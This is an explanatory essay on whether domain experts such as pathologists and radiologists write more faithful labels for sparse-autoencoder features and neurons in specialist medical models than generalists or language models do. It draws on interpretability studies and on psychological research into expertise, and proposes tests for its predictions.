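# Do domain experts find different and better explanations of model internals than generalists?

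## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One common approach is to split the network's internal activity into pieces, work out what each piece responds to, and give it a short name, such as "text about mathematics" or "curved edges". Almost anyone can name the pieces of a network trained on everyday photographs or ordinary prose. But naming may require someone who knows the field when the network works on material that most people have never looked at closely, such as stained tissue, protein sequences or chess positions. The question is whether these experts choose different names than generalists do, and whether their names are better.

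### From a tissue slide to a list of features

A neural network takes numbers as input and passes them through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers call the numbers between the input and the output activations.

A specialist model is a network trained on the data of one field, such as pathology, in which doctors diagnose disease from cells and tissue. A pathologist normally looks at a thin stained slice of tissue under a microscope, and a scan of that slice can run to billions of pixels. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) cut such scans into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels and fed each tile to a pathology model called UNI2-h, which turned it into a list of 1,536 numbers. Another network used the lists from all the tiles to predict something about the whole slide, such as whether the tissue was normal or cancerous.

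The obvious way to find out what those 1,536 numbers stand for is to name each unit, the single neuron or filter that contributes one number to the list. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, went through all 384 positions in the output of another pathology model, PLUTO, by hand. Most had no single clear meaning. Number 27, for example, went up with larger cells, with a purple background rather than a red one, and with cells that were not elongated. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mixture in other networks, where neurons with one clear meaning sit in the same layer as neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network can store more patterns than it has neurons if it spreads each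 pattern over many of them.

If that is right, the thing to name is a direction in the activity, a particular blend of all 1,536 numbers. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and the usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it. The encoder of Qin and colleagues computes

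$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ has 1,536 entries and $z$ has 12,288. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature on one tile, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping the sum of the entries of $z$ small. Keeping the sum small leaves only a few features active on any tile. Training uses no labels for structures such as glands or nuclei. Qin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 141 million unlabeled tiles from 8,641 patients.

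The gain over single units can be large. Feature 1736, one of the 3,072 that Le and colleagues extracted from PLUTO, had a correlation of 0.7 with the count of plasma cells (immune cells that make antibodies) and less than 0.1 with the counts of four other cell types. The best single position in PLUTO's original list reached 0.29 for plasma cells and also rose with the counts of two other kinds of immune cell.

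Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), citing earlier work, note in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* that two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points can learn different sets of features. Some features recur. Le and colleagues found a close match for their plasma-cell feature, with a correlation of 0.96, in an autoencoder trained on other slides. But a labeller works on one of several possible decompositions, and some of its features may have no simple description in anyone's vocabulary.

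### Putting a name to a feature

The features have numbers but no names. To label one, a person runs many inputs through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature, and writes down what the top few have in common. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from language models that anyone who reads English could label. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is about mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about misspellings.

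Tissue can be harder to interpret without training. Qin and colleagues kept the ten highest tiles for each feature, and the patterns they identified included "trabecular hepatic architecture" (liver cells arranged in plates) and "cytoplasmic vacuolization" (bubbles inside the cell body). Someone who had never studied tissue might well describe the bubbles but would be unlikely to recognise the tissue as liver.

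So the observer's training matters. A domain expert has trained in the field the model works in, as a pathologist has for tissue slides or a grandmaster has for chess. An interpretability researcher has trained in studying the inside of neural networks, and may know no more about tissue than most people do. A lay person has neither kind of training. The researcher and the lay person are both generalists when it comes to the slides, but grouping them together would be a mistake, because only the researcher has learned how features go wrong.

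The fourth labeller is a language model, which does most of the labelling in practice because there are too many features for people to label. Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an autoencoder for language models at 16,384 to 262,144 features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed a language model 40 short excerpts per feature and had it write the label, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features, far less than a pathologist would charge. Researchers have also automated labelling for specialist models. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a language model to describe the features of medical imaging models. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis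 generation from whole-slide classifiers*, used models trained on pathology images and text to replace manual interpretation, which they call a bottleneck.

A newer method needs no example inputs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) are language models trained to turn an activation directly into text, and Anthropic warns that the text sometimes includes invented details. Kim and colleagues note a related weakness in automated labels: different language models often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and there is no ground truth to show which is right.

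Experts can also supply the terms for naming features without looking at the features themselves, if an algorithm does the matching. Zafeiriou and colleagues used prostate samples on which panels of three pathologists had outlined patterns such as fused glands or cords of cells. The researchers then adjusted an autoencoder so that some of its features tracked the outlines, which gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features.

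### Different, and better

An expert and a lay person can label a feature in different words without disagreeing about the model. The tiles that most activate feature 1736 show cells with an off-centre nucleus in pale blue surroundings. A careful lay person could write exactly that, and a pathologist would write "plasma cells". If the two descriptions pick out the same tiles, they differ only in vocabulary. The two labellers disagree about the model only if their labels lead to different predictions, so that on some tile one expects the feature to be active and the other does not.

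"Better" is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. By these definitions, a label is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it and faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and it can be either one without the other.

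Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a made-up system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use this system do better at their task because a sensible-looking explanation indicates that the answer is right, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. They argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

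This rule matters for domain experts because the easiest way to find out whether their labels are better is to ask them, and their approval measures plausibility. Pathologists may well prefer a label in the language of pathology, but that preference is no evidence about the network. Nobody can confirm that a label is correct just by reading it, though people can still write labels or use them to make predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a test that compares a model's actual output with what people predict from an explanation.

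They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any short explanation leaves something out. "Better" therefore means more faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness with proxies. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that different proxies can lead to different verdicts on how faithful an explanation is.

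### Four steps, and one invented feature

Labelling a feature involves four jobs, and expertise may not help equally with each. Suppose, for example, that a hospital trains a network to detect cancer in slides of lung tissue, and an autoencoder extracts feature 811 from it. The ten tiles that activate this feature most strongly all contain small black granules.

**Noticing** means picking out what the tiles share. Everybody will see the black in these tiles. A pathologist may also see that the granules lie inside large cells, that the cells are macrophages (scavengers that swallow debris), and that they sit in the thin walls between air spaces. The feature could respond to any of these, and the labeller can't tell which by looking harder at the same ten tiles.

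Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features can be active on nearly the same images, in the same regions, while one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. In their test, a language model described features from the images that activated them most, then used each description to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one of the two vision networks tested, the model was right 74.1% of the time on a broad collection of everyday images, but only 62.8% on North American birds and 61.5% on car models. Specialist models have to make subtle distinctions within a narrow field, so the drop is a bad sign for generalist labels. No birdwatchers took part, so the study doesn't show that they would have done better.

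**Naming.** The lay person writes "black specks", while the pathologist writes "anthracotic macrophages", meaning macrophages loaded with inhaled carbon. The pathologist's label is plausible, since Le and colleagues found a feature for these cells in PLUTO, in the same cluster as one for leftover brown stain and one for marker ink. But it specifies both a substance and a type of cell, so it can be wrong in more ways. If feature 811 responds to any fine black grain, including ink, then "black specks" is the more faithful label, even if pathologists prefer the other.

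Experts and generalists may both lack the words to explain model internals. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that models form concepts for which people have no word, and that using a familiar word encourages researchers to assume the model's concept matches their own. They prefer to coin new words. An expert knows more words than a lay person, which helps when one of them fits the model's concept but may mislead the expert when a word only nearly fits.

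**Testing.** *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis. It rates the evidence as weak if only a selection of top examples supports the label, stronger if the label predicts activation on unseen inputs, and stronger still if the label also holds up against hard negatives, which are lookalike inputs chosen to make it fail. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone tend to be crisp and specific but miss much of what activates the feature more weakly.

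For feature 811, the lookalikes would include ink, stain residue, macrophages with no carbon in them, and the dark pigment of a skin cancer that has spread to the lung. A pathologist knows these exist and where to find slides of them. An interpretability researcher is more likely to think of checking the weak activations, and knows how to run an ablation (setting the feature to zero and seeing how the model's output changes).

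Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature, which a label can leave open even when it accurately describes when the feature is active. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features they had named for each grade of prostate cancer growth, the grading network lost between 49% and 98% of its predictions of that grade. This was a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and activity. The result is good evidence that the grading depends on the named features as a group, but weaker evidence that each of the 69 has the right name.

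**Judging.** If the pathologist's label passes, and ablating feature 811 makes the network much less likely to report cancer, someone still has to judge whether carbon should count as evidence. Carbon collects in the lungs of smokers and of people who live in dirty air, and it is not a sign of a tumour. But smokers get lung cancer more often, so carbon and cancer will tend to appear together in the hospital's slides. For a model that is supposed to find tumour in the tissue in front of it, carbon is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the model is supposed to detect. For a model meant to estimate a patient's risk, a pathologist might accept it. The interpretability researcher can't settle this from the activations. A language model may have been trained on the relevant textbook, but somebody still has to know to ask the question.

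Qin and colleagues describe two warning signs that call for this kind of judgement. A model's prediction may change when nothing of diagnostic interest in the tissue has changed, which suggests that it depends on something like stain intensity. Or the prediction may stay the same when the tissue has changed in a way a pathologist would consider decisive. Recognising either sign requires a view about what should matter in a slide, but that view must not influence the testing. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise bar human-provided correct answers from tests of faithfulness, because such answers bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. A pathologist who rejects the label "marker ink" because ink has no place in a diagnosis may be right about diagnosis, but the network may still be using the ink.

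## What trained people perceive that others do not

In the lung example, a pathologist sees macrophages where a lay person sees black specks. Psychologists have studied differences like this since the 1940s, mostly in chess players, physicists, and experts on birds or trees. Their experiments didn't involve neural networks, so they can't show that experts write better labels. But they do suggest where experts should and shouldn't have an advantage, and each of the main findings leads to a testable prediction. As a proxy for a label's faithfulness, the predictions all use how accurately a reader of the label can tell which new inputs will activate the feature.

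### Familiar patterns

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%.

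Chase and Simon also shuffled the pieces at random. The master's lead disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item. They counted pieces that he placed within two seconds of each other as one chunk. Of his 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three stock types: chains of pawns, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

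The study tested only three players, but its result matched earlier work by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot. However, Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed later experiments with random boards and found that strong players generally keep a small lead even there, perhaps because a shuffled board contains a few familiar groups by accident.

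A labeller has an easier task than these players in one respect, because the tiles stay in view. Chase and Simon also let the players look back at the position as often as they liked while copying it. The master picked up no more pieces per glance than the beginner (2.0 each, against 2.8 for the amateur). He was only somewhat faster, taking 2.8 seconds between pieces when he looked back, compared with the beginner's 3.5. This suggests that unlimited viewing time would remove much of an expert's advantage. But a labeller comparing ten tiles must remember what was in the others while looking closely at one, and "macrophage" is easier to remember than "large pale cell with something dark in it".

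If expertise in reading tissue works like expertise in chess, pathologists should have a large lead over lay people in labelling features whose top-activating tiles show structures that pathologists regularly see, and almost no lead on other features. To test this, a separate panel of pathologists would have to sort the features into familiar and unfamiliar before anyone labelled them. Otherwise the labellers might call a feature familiar just because they had found it easy to name. The prediction fails if the pathologists' lead is as large on unfamiliar features as on familiar ones. A small lead on unfamiliar features would not refute it, because Gobet and Simon found that stronger chess players have a small advantage even in recalling random positions.

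When the chess players could remember no more pieces, they often seemed to work out where the rest ought to be, and the master did this more than the others. This is a good strategy in chess, where, according to de Groot, a player can get more than 44% of a position right just by setting up an average position from master games. But a labeller who does the same will describe tissue that isn't there. A pathologist who has seen carbon inside macrophages hundreds of times might well report macrophages on a tile where the grains are lying loose.

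### What experts group together, and how finely they name it

Recalling a chess position differs from labelling, which requires saying what several examples have in common. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) studied a task closer to labelling. Eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 mechanics problems, each on a card, by how they would solve them. They could not use pencil or paper.

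The PhD students and undergraduates sorted the problems into about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but they used different criteria. Of the 20 categories that more than one person used, only five appeared in both groups. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven of them put together two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

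In a second experiment, Chi and her co-authors wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the underlying law varied separately. Two problems could have identical wording except for the final question, yet need different laws. One novice sorted entirely by surface features, filing two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their text mentioned energy, although both were about momentum. A physics professor's piles matched the researchers' analysis for all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, using physical laws but splitting the force problems by the objects in them. The paper describes these results one sorter at a time, so they illustrate the first experiment more than they add to it.

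Chi's instruction to sort problems by solution favoured the PhD students, who knew more ways to solve them. Later work also makes the contrast between experts and novices less stark. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on the underlying principle but did clearly worse when problems shared surface features. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use principles too. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three introductory classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and their findings contrasted with those of Chi and her co-authors. This work suggests that generalists can sometimes see more than surface features.

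In pathology, things that look the same can have different causes, and the same process can look different in different organs. Brown granules in a cell may be iron from an old bleed or melanin. Dead tissue keeps its outlines for a while in the kidney but turns to liquid in the brain. If pathologists resemble the PhD students, they will tend to label features by cause, while lay people label them by appearance. Which label is more faithful depends on the network, as it did with the black specks in the lung.

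So the pathologists should label a feature better than lay people when it tracks a cause whose appearance varies, but no better, or even worse, when it tracks an appearance that can have several causes. Researchers could test this by copying Chi's crossed design with tiles, measuring whether each feature tracks cause or appearance, and comparing the two groups' labels. If the pathologists' margin were the same for both types of feature, the prediction would be wrong. Experts may not help much with a model whose features mostly track colour and texture.

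Experts also tend to use narrower names. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience, and treated each group as novices in the other's field. Participants named pictures shown about every two seconds. They used a specific name, such as "beagle" or "robin", on 57% of trials in their own field and 21% in the other field, where they otherwise said "dog" or "bird".

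The novices nearly always knew the specific names but hadn't thought to use them. When Tanaka and Taylor asked for the names afterwards, only 3% of the trials involved a picture that the participant couldn't name specifically. Some of the difference between an expert's label and a lay person's might therefore go away if the instructions asked for the narrowest description that fits. Part of it would remain for tissue, because most people know what a robin is but have never heard of a plasma cell.

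A reaction-time experiment suggests that experts differ in how they recognise objects, not only in how they name them. Participants read a name and then confirmed that it matched a picture. Bird experts confirmed a specific bird name almost as quickly as the word "bird" (635 milliseconds against 616). For dogs, the same experts took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm "dog". *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes the general pattern as a downward shift, in which experts recognise objects in their field at a more specific level than novices do.

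A narrow label helps if the feature is equally narrow. But suppose a feature responds to several kinds of immune cell, and plasma cells fill most of the top ten tiles. A pathologist may write "plasma cells", and a reader of that label won't expect the feature to respond to the other kinds. A lay person may write "small purple dots", and the reader will expect activity in many places where there is none. Tanaka and Taylor's results therefore predict that expert labels will apply to fewer inputs than lay labels for the same features, and that a larger share of their errors will be misses rather than false alarms.

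This would worsen the problem Paulo and colleagues found, that labels written from top examples alone tend to miss weaker activations. An obvious fix to try would be showing the expert some weakly activating tiles.

### Which expert?

Tanaka and Taylor's average of 57% combines two very different rates. The bird experts used specific names for birds on 74% of trials, while the dog experts used them for dogs on only 40%. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the rates differ because birdwatching is mostly identifying species, while dog experts handle, train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the 12 dog experts had direct experience with the breeds in the pictures.

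Trees allow a cleaner comparison because people in different jobs work with the same ones. Medin, Lynch and colleagues reported in 1997 that taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers sorted the same trees differently. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, a 1996 chapter by Coley, Medin and colleagues, describes the three jobs. The taxonomists did research, consulting and teaching. The landscapers chose trees that would suit a site and need little care. The maintenance workers planted, pruned and treated trees in parks and along streets, and removed damaged and diseased ones. All had worked with trees for at least ten years.

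Coley and his co-authors asked taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers which of two invented diseases probably affects more other kinds of tree. In one question, disease A affects the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, while disease B affects two species of birch. A disease that strikes two very different trees seems likely to strike many others, so someone who reasons from diversity will pick A. Across all the questions, the taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, the landscapers 71% and the maintenance workers 27%. On the birch question, almost all the maintenance workers picked B. Many argued that the disease would have more chances to spread because birches catch diseases easily and are planted everywhere.

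The maintenance workers had a good reason for their answer and hadn't made a mistake. Coley and colleagues stress that such questions have no obviously correct answer. They had earlier asked similar questions about mammals of Michigan undergraduates, who knew little about the animals, and of Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who knew their local mammals well. The undergraduates chose the more diverse pair 96% of the time, and the Itzaj 35%. The Itzaj were often thinking about where the animals live and how a disease might pass between them. On this measure the taxonomists look more like the undergraduates than like the maintenance workers, so it's hard to place these groups on a single scale from novice to expert.

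What counts as a typical tree depends on who is judging. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) had 24 tree experts and 20 novices rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each one was. The novices based their ratings on familiarity. The experts gave high ratings to very tall species and low ratings to weedy ones, and what predicted their ratings also varied with their type of expertise. Expertise could similarly influence a labeller who has to decide what ten tiles are examples of.

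"Pathologist" is about as loose a description as "tree expert". Someone who diagnoses tumours, someone who studies kidney disease and the technician who cuts and stains the slides all know tissue, but they look at it for different reasons. People in the same job should therefore agree more closely on labels for the same features than people in different jobs. If two tumour pathologists agree with each other no more often than either agrees with a kidney specialist or a technician, the tree results don't apply here. If the results do apply, a study that uses five tumour pathologists has sampled only one point of view. The technician might well be the best person to label the features for leftover stain and marker ink that Le and colleagues found in PLUTO.

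### Feedback about disease, but not about networks

People can have decades of experience and still have poor judgement. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about when experience produces skill. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions without comparing options. They disagreed less than they had expected, and in a joint 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that intuition becomes skilled only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, so that the available cues indicate what is going on, and the person must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

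Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who predict the price of individual stocks don't meet the first condition, because any useful public information would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, meaning that its cues are reasonably dependable.

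Labelling meets these conditions less well, and it is doubtful that it meets even the first, a regular environment. The labeller's cues are the tiles that activate a feature most strongly, and they need to indicate everything the feature responds to. Sometimes they do this well, as with the plasma-cell feature in PLUTO, but other features may have no simple description. The environment is therefore regular for some features and irregular for others, and the labeller can't tell which from the tiles.

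The second condition is usually not met at all. A pathologist who calls a growth malignant may learn from a molecular test, a colleague, the surgeon, or eventually the patient's medical record whether the diagnosis was right. A pathologist who labels feature 811 "anthracotic macrophages" normally gets no feedback on whether the network responds to those cells. The label makes two claims, that the tiles show these cells and that the cells are what activates the feature. Years of practice support the pathologist's judgement on the first, but the pathologist may never have been corrected on a claim like the second.

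Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule in the professions. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and occupations in which they perform poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors were on both lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein also find that people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how it feels, so a pathologist who is rightly confident about the cells can feel just as confident about the network.

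Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Checking a label against the same ten tiles that suggested it is similarly misleading, because the label will nearly always fit. Asking a second pathologist to look at those tiles is only slightly better.

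Knowing about networks doesn't by itself solve this problem for interpretability researchers. They get the kind of feedback that builds skill only if they routinely test their labels on new inputs instead of writing a label and going on to the next feature, and even then the skill may not be about tissue. Feedback on labels is easier to provide than feedback on diagnoses, because a program can record which new tiles activate a feature, and the labeller can find out within minutes how many of them the label predicted.

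If Kahneman and Klein are right, practice without feedback won't make a pathologist better at labelling. To test this, one group of pathologists could label 200 features without learning any results, while a second group labels the same features and sees a score on new tiles after each one. The first group's last 50 labels should be about as accurate as its first 50, and the second group's should be more accurate. Clear improvement in the first group would refute the prediction. If neither group improved, the first condition probably wasn't met, because the top tiles may not contain cues dependable enough for anyone to learn from.

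## What specialists found when they labelled specialist models

Researchers have rarely asked doctors to label the internals of medical networks. The most complete attempts concern mammograms, bowel tissue, medical text and prostate tissue, and in each case the networks contained patterns that doctors have names for. How much we can learn about expertise from these results depends on which units or features the researchers selected and what they asked the doctors to do.

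### Familiar findings in mammograms

The oldest of these studies, *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), labelled single units. The researchers took four networks that had learned to recognise everyday photographs and trained them further on mammograms (breast X-rays) from a public collection of 2,500 examinations. They cut the images into overlapping patches and trained the networks only to tell whether a patch contained a cancerous lesion.

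For each unit in the late layers, the researchers collected the patches that activated it most and highlighted the region responsible. Two radiologists who specialise in breast imaging and one medical physicist, all co-authors of the paper, then reviewed lists of 40 to 50 units in an online survey. For each unit, they answered whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was, and how it related to breast cancer. They could also open the whole mammogram that a patch came from.

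Wu and colleagues compared the labels of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary that radiologists use to report on mammograms. Much of that vocabulary appeared in the labels, although nobody had given the networks these categories. Some units responded to masses with spikes radiating from the edge, others to calcifications (calcium deposits that look like white specks) or to distortions in the breast's normal structure. One label, "pectoralis muscle" (the chest muscle), matched no BI-RADS category. Some units had no clear connection with breast cancer, and others responded to both masses and calcifications.

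This comparison is hard to turn into a success rate because it was qualitative, and the paper reports neither the share of units that matched BI-RADS nor how often the three readers agreed. The researchers chose some units at random and others because their top patches mostly contained cancer. A breast radiologist is likely to find something to name in patches with cancer, so the labelled units probably look more familiar than a random sample would.

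In a follow-up, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, chose units by their effect on the network's answer instead. They trained one network to sort patches into normal, benign and malignant. Its last convolutional layer had 2,048 units, too many for anyone to label, so they calculated each unit's influence on each decision:

$$I_{u,c} = w_{u,c}\,\max_p a_u(p)$$

Here $a_u(p)$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ in the image, and $w_{u,c}$ is the weight connecting the unit to class $c$. For each of the three classes, they kept the 20 units that were most often influential, 60 in total. On an average test image, the 20 units for the malignant class filled about 76% of the eight most influential places, compared with 70% for the benign class and 59% for the normal class.

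Influence in this sense is close to a unit's effect on the answer but not identical to it. This type of network averages each unit over all $P$ positions before applying the weights, so the score for a class is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_u w_{u,c}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_u(p),$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. Suppose there are 49 positions and two units, both with a weight of 0.5. One has an activation of 8 at a single position and zero elsewhere. Its influence is 4, but it adds only about 0.08 to the score. The other has an activation of 2 everywhere, so its influence is 1 and it adds 1 to the score. The measure therefore favours units that respond strongly to something small, like a calcification. That may suit a radiologist, for whom one small spot can decide the diagnosis, but it also tilts the selection towards the kind of thing radiologists look for.

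Setting a unit in this layer to zero lowers the score by exactly that unit's term in the sum. The researchers could therefore have calculated the effect of every ablation from the same equation, but they didn't report any.

A radiologist and a medical physicist labelled the 60 units, and at least one of them named a medical phenomenon in 45. This criterion is lenient because it would include a unit that one expert named and the other found meaningless, or one to which they gave incompatible names.

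Some of the labels are much more specific than a lay person's would be. The experts labelled one unit "benign vascular calcifications" and another "malignant pleomorphic calcifications", where pleomorphic means varied in shape. Someone without training might well have written "white specks" for both. If the two units respond to different kinds of calcification, the experts' labels will predict their activity better than "white specks" would. But the survey asked the experts how each phenomenon relates to cancer, so "benign" and "malignant" could also be their own diagnosis of a few patches. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the labels on new patches, and the experts made no predictions about any.

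Two of the errors that Wu and colleagues describe give some reason to doubt the experts' labels. In one, the network classified a benign mass as malignant, and the experts had labelled the unit with the most influence towards "malignant" as calcified vessels, a harmless finding. In the other, the network classified a malignant calcification as benign, and one of the units that pushed it that way had a label ending in "very suspicious". The researchers treat these cases as clues to what confused the network. They may be right, but it's also possible that the labels were incomplete, and that the "calcified vessels" unit also responds to something that is associated with cancer.

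The researchers checked the labels against written reports. For each mammogram they had held back, they scored how similar in meaning the labels of the most influential units were to the original radiologist's description. The average score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. But they didn't calculate the score for labels from randomly chosen units. Since the labels and reports all draw on the same small vocabulary, even a wrong label would score above zero.

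Neither mammogram study also compared its network with one trained only on everyday photographs, so nobody knows how many of the mammogram units were new. The networks had first been trained on such photographs, and a unit labelled "masses with smooth edges" might already have responded to smooth round shapes before mammogram training. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* includes this kind of comparison for tissue. Some features in a pathology model tracked the counts of particular cell types, and such features were missing from a model trained on natural images. This suggests that specialist training can create features that everyday words may not be enough to describe.

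### One concept or several

A label only makes sense if the feature has one meaning, or few enough meanings to list. Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Histoscope*, tested whether a program can recognise such features without a pathologist. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of UNI, a pathology model, using patches of bowel tissue that already had diagnostic classes. The autoencoder has 49,152 features, of which 250 are active on any patch, according to its model card (mnhcorp, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*).

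Their tool, also called Histoscope, uses precision and recall to measure how well each feature picks out the patches of each diagnostic class. Precision is the share of the selected patches that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's patches that the feature selects. The tool lowers the activation threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. A feature with a large area for one class looks like a detector for that class, and the tool labels it single-concept. A feature whose activity is spread over several classes looks mixed.

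Two pathologists then judged panels of patches in a blinded study. They confirmed all 50 features the tool had labelled single-concept, but judged 32 of the 38 it had labelled mixed to be single-concept as well. The tool's labels matched the pathologists' judgments for 64% of the 88 features. Labelling every feature single-concept would have matched for 93%.

The tool went wrong mostly because it judged features by diagnostic class, and the same visible structure can appear in several classes. Suppose a feature responds to every pool of mucus and nothing else, and such pools appear equally often in three classes. Only a third of the feature's patches will belong to each class, so its precision will be low and the tool will call it mixed, even though a pathologist would see mucus in every patch.

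This is good evidence against using diagnostic classes to decide whether a feature has one meaning. It's weaker evidence for the value of pathologists, because the tool relied on class membership and never compared how the patches looked. A lay person might also have noticed the same pale blue pools in all the panels. Pathologists may even see a single theme where the network responds to two separate appearances, because they know that two different-looking patches show the same process. They judged whether the patches belonged together, which is a question of plausibility, and the reported result includes neither an ablation nor a prediction test.

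The sample was also a very small part of the dictionary. Hossain and colleagues report that 82% of all panels showed a single concept. That fits 82 panels out of 100 but not 82 out of 88, so the pathologists probably judged about a dozen more panels that belonged to neither group. Even 100 features would be 0.2% of the dictionary's 49,152.

### Predicting activity from a label

Doctors have also taken the test that the mammogram studies lacked, though with labels written by a language model. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied search systems that find medical passages for a question. Such a system turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, then returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. The researchers, who work at the healthcare company Doctolib, trained sparse autoencoders on these lists. The one used for the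 main results had 3,072 features, with 64 active on any text.

MedGemma, a small medical language model, wrote the labels. For each feature, it received the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, plus two passages that didn't activate it. The same model then received a label and a new text and estimated the probability that the feature was active. None of the new texts came from articles that had supplied the examples. Across the 2,379 features that the researchers could score this way, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the features' actual activity. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections of medical text that weren't used to train the autoencoder.

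Five medical experts then did the same task for 30 features, with one passage for each. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts read each label and passage and answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). The average of their five answers was right for 27 of the 30 passages, and its correlation with whether the passage activated the feature was 0.81.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.44 doesn't establish that doctors are far better than the language model. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, the top 2.5% of those they could score, so the labels for these features had already worked. The average of five people also tends to beat a single person, because their mistakes partly cancel out. With only 30 passages, a result of 27 would not be surprising if the experts' true rate for such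 features were anywhere between about 74% and 97%.

In all three mistakes, the experts expected no activity where there was some. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but labels based on top examples tend to be too narrow, which would lead to misses like these.

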